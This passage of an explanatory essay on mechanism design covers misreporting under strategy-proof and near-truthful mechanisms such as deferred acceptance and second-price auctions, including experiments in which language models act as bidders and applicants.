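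In other mechanisms, participants can still report honestly when regret is low. Lubin and Parkes describe exchanges for bundles of goods where some payment rules left most participants with little regret. In the equilibria researchers computed for those rules, participants reported close to the truth, but the computations allowed only a restricted set of strategies.

Lubin and Parkes also describe *tolerable manipulability*, a standard for mechanisms that do not rely on everyone being honest. A mechanism meets it by doing at least as well as any strategy-proof mechanism when all participants are strategic, and better than any of them when some are honest. Researchers have found such a mechanism for allocating items over time without payments. The park rule fails the standard because the city could instead charge every resident $1 regardless of her answer. This would be strategy-proof and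 would produce the full park, although residents with no use for it would also have to pay.

### Misreports when truth is the best strategy

Much of the evidence that people misreport even under strategy-proof mechanisms comes from *deferred acceptance*, a procedure for matching applicants to schools or jobs. Each applicant applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. A rejection never hurts an applicant's chances further down her list, so ranking schools in her true order is a dominant strategy.

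Israel uses a version of this procedure for master's programmes in psychology. Applicants can rank the same place with and without funding as separate options. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* shows that applicants often claim to prefer the place without funding. Probably few of them really do. The others may have thought that asking for money would hurt their chances. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the organisers had emphasised in numerous ways that the mechanism was strategy-proof, and that applicants had plenty of time to learn the rules.

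*The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries and finds that a substantial percentage of participants in deferred acceptance also misreport. Misreporting is more common among people with lower cognitive ability and among those who expect stronger competition. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) surveyed third-year students at one American medical school about the national residency match. Of the 140 who responded, 88 said their perceived competitiveness would at least moderately influence how they ranked programmes. These were stated intentions at a single school, but they suggest that many students do not think of strategic ranking as dishonest.

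In laboratory experiments, researchers assign the preferences, so they can see who misreports. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, review this work and cite truthful-report rates between 30% and 72% under deferred acceptance. One experiment they discuss compared deferred acceptance with *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, which is not strategy-proof. If an applicant holds a place long enough to cause someone else's rejection but later loses it, the adjusted procedure cancels that claim and reruns the match, which can give some applicants a school they prefer. Between 65% and 70% of participants reported truthfully under the adjusted procedure, compared with 45% to 55% under the strategy-proof original.

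People also misreport in second-price auctions. *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) notes that they tend to bid more than the item is worth to them. The cost-of-manipulation argument may help explain this. Suppose a bidder values an item at $100 and the highest rival bid is uniform between $0 and $200. If she bids $105, she loses money only when the rival bid falls between $100 and $105, so she loses about 6 cents on average. She may keep overbidding because that loss is too small to teach her otherwise, just as a gain of 6 cents may be too small to tempt an honest bidder to lie.

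Some misreports under deferred acceptance do the applicant no harm. An applicant with no chance at a famous school gets the same place whether she lists it first or leaves it out. Strategy-proofness guarantees that she does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by misreporting, but not that she does better.

### Making the best strategy obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter condition for people who find it hard to reason through every case. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a participant could first deviate from it, the best possible result of deviating is no better than the worst possible result of keeping to it. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if everyone has such a strategy.

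In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at $100 may lose and earn nothing if she bids honestly. If she bids $90, she might win at a price of $1 and earn $99. Truthful bidding is therefore not obviously dominant, because the best result of lying is better than the worst result of telling the truth. To see that bidding $90 is a mistake, she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

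In an *ascending clock auction*, the price rises steadily and bidders drop out until one is left. When the price is $60, a bidder who values the item at $100 earns nothing by dropping out, and at worst earns nothing by staying in until $100. When the price passes $100, dropping out still earns her nothing, and staying in can only lose her money. At each price, she can choose correctly without thinking about her rivals.

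Zhu and colleagues cite Li's experiments among the evidence that people bid closer to their values in clock auctions, but the reason is less clear. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch replicated Li's comparison with intermediate formats and found that dynamic bidding by itself had no significant effect. Nearly all of the difference came from details of the feedback that should not matter in theory. They conclude that people learn from feedback and that how an auction presents it matters a great deal.

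Obvious strategy-proofness is also not always possible. Deferred acceptance generally has no obviously strategy-proof version, although one exists when schools' priorities do not form certain cycles. The problem is harder for near-truthful mechanisms because truthful reporting is sometimes not the best strategy, so a designer cannot make it obvious that it always is.

### Language models as participants

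Software could make useful lies easy to find, which would undermine the argument that the effort of finding them deters lying. It could also follow a dominant strategy more reliably than people do. Hoshino and colleagues tested both possibilities in matching markets with five applicants and five places. Language models acted for the applicants and were given everyone's preferences, which made manipulation as easy as possible. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, and each setting was run 100 times.

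The table compares the models with people. *Random serial dictatorship* lets applicants choose in a random order. In *top trading cycles*, applicants can trade their priorities at different schools.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for applicants | People truthful | Models truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | about 70% | 87% |
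| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 56–96% | mostly 70–90% for Gemini |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the models received the same instructions and preferences as the people. The models reported truthfully more often than people under both mechanisms, but unlike people, they lied more under the mechanism that is not strategy-proof. Many of those lies backfired, perhaps because the adjusted procedure is complicated. Under the Boston mechanism, which is easier to exploit, the models lied often and usually gained from it.

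These results offer some support for relying on complexity to deter lies, but it may not last. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model might find the lies that these two missed. The experiment also covered only five sets of preferences, so its many repetitions provide little evidence about other markets. Some models named the mechanism or its dominant strategy unprompted, which suggests that they were partly recalling textbooks and might do worse with an unfamiliar mechanism.

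The models were also less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described admission to high schools or nurseries, although the rules were identical. This difference appeared mainly in GPT-5.2.

Zhu and colleagues studied how descriptions of the rules affect behaviour. They chose weaker models from 2024 so that their mistakes would be easy to see: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 27B. They ran each condition 50 times. In the auctions, three bidders had values between $0 and $49. In the matching task, four students ranked four schools, and they measured error as the share of school pairs that a student ranked in the wrong order.

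| Version of the task | Average underbid in the auction | Ranking error in deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $2.67 | 4.2% |
| Possible outcomes laid out as a tree | $1.13 | 1.7% |
| Short explanation of why truth is safe | $1.53 | 0.2% |
| Prompt to consider what rivals expect | $3.47 | 9.1% |
| Obviously strategy-proof version | $0.49 | 0% |

The models bid too little, whereas people tend to overbid. Asking the models to think about their rivals made them worse at both bidding and ranking schools. A short explanation nearly eliminated the ranking errors. It included the line "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and explained that a ranking sets the order in which schools consider a student, not whether they consider her.

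The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a model could answer correctly just by reading the prompt. In that version, the prompt showed the model its own preference order and asked whether a particular school was its favourite among those left.

Two models can also behave very differently under the same rules. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Llama models. The winning bidder valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. In all 60 auctions the item still went to the bidder who valued it most, so checking only efficiency would have missed the difference. Both models are weak by current standards, and the sample is so small that even 30 truthful bids out of 30 are consistent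 with a misreport rate of almost 10%.

These experiments show that the description of a mechanism and the choice of model affect honesty. None of them varied the gain from lying while keeping the rest of the mechanism the same, so they don't show how small a gain must be before participants ignore it.

### Advice, fairness and data

The organiser of a strategy-proof mechanism can honestly advise everyone to report the truth, but the psychology match shows that people may not follow this advice. Explaining why the truth is safe helped the language models a great deal. It may help people less, since Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a new explanation of deferred acceptance improved people's understanding but changed their behaviour only modestly.

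An organiser has to be more careful when advising participants in a near-truthful mechanism. She can honestly say that nobody can gain more than 90 cents by lying, or that nobody is likely to know enough to gain. If finding a profitable lie is too hard, Lubin and Parkes suggest telling participants "don't bother to try". Under the efficiency-adjusted match, she can say that a participant who learns only the result, and not the others' preferences, can never be certain afterwards that a lie would have served her better.

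*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that when Google began selling advertisements by generalised second-price auction, it wrongly claimed that bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy. In the earlier example of that auction, an advertiser who followed this advice would have given up $710.

The fairness argument for strategy-proofness holds only for participants who recognise or trust that reporting truthfully is best for them. An applicant who turns down funding because she fears rejection can lose a scholarship, and misreporting is associated with lower cognitive ability, which suggests that some groups are more prone to such mistakes than others. But she can avoid the loss by reporting truthfully, without studying the other applicants, whereas an honest family under the Boston mechanism can lose a place to a better-informed one.

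A near-truthful mechanism limits only what a participant loses through her own honesty. If half the residents in the park example lie, the city builds half a park, and the liars end up with $50 each and the honest residents with $49. An honest resident loses only 90 cents by not lying, but other people's lies cost her $50. Lubin and Parkes make the related point that a mechanism can make the group better off by relying on some people to be honest against their own interest, but that this is unfair to those people.

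False reports also mislead anyone who later uses the data. If everyone in the park example lies, the city will record that nobody wants a park, even though no resident gained more than 90 cents by lying. Data from strategy-proof mechanisms can mislead too. An official who took the psychology applicants' rankings literally might conclude that many students would rather not have scholarships, and cut the funding.
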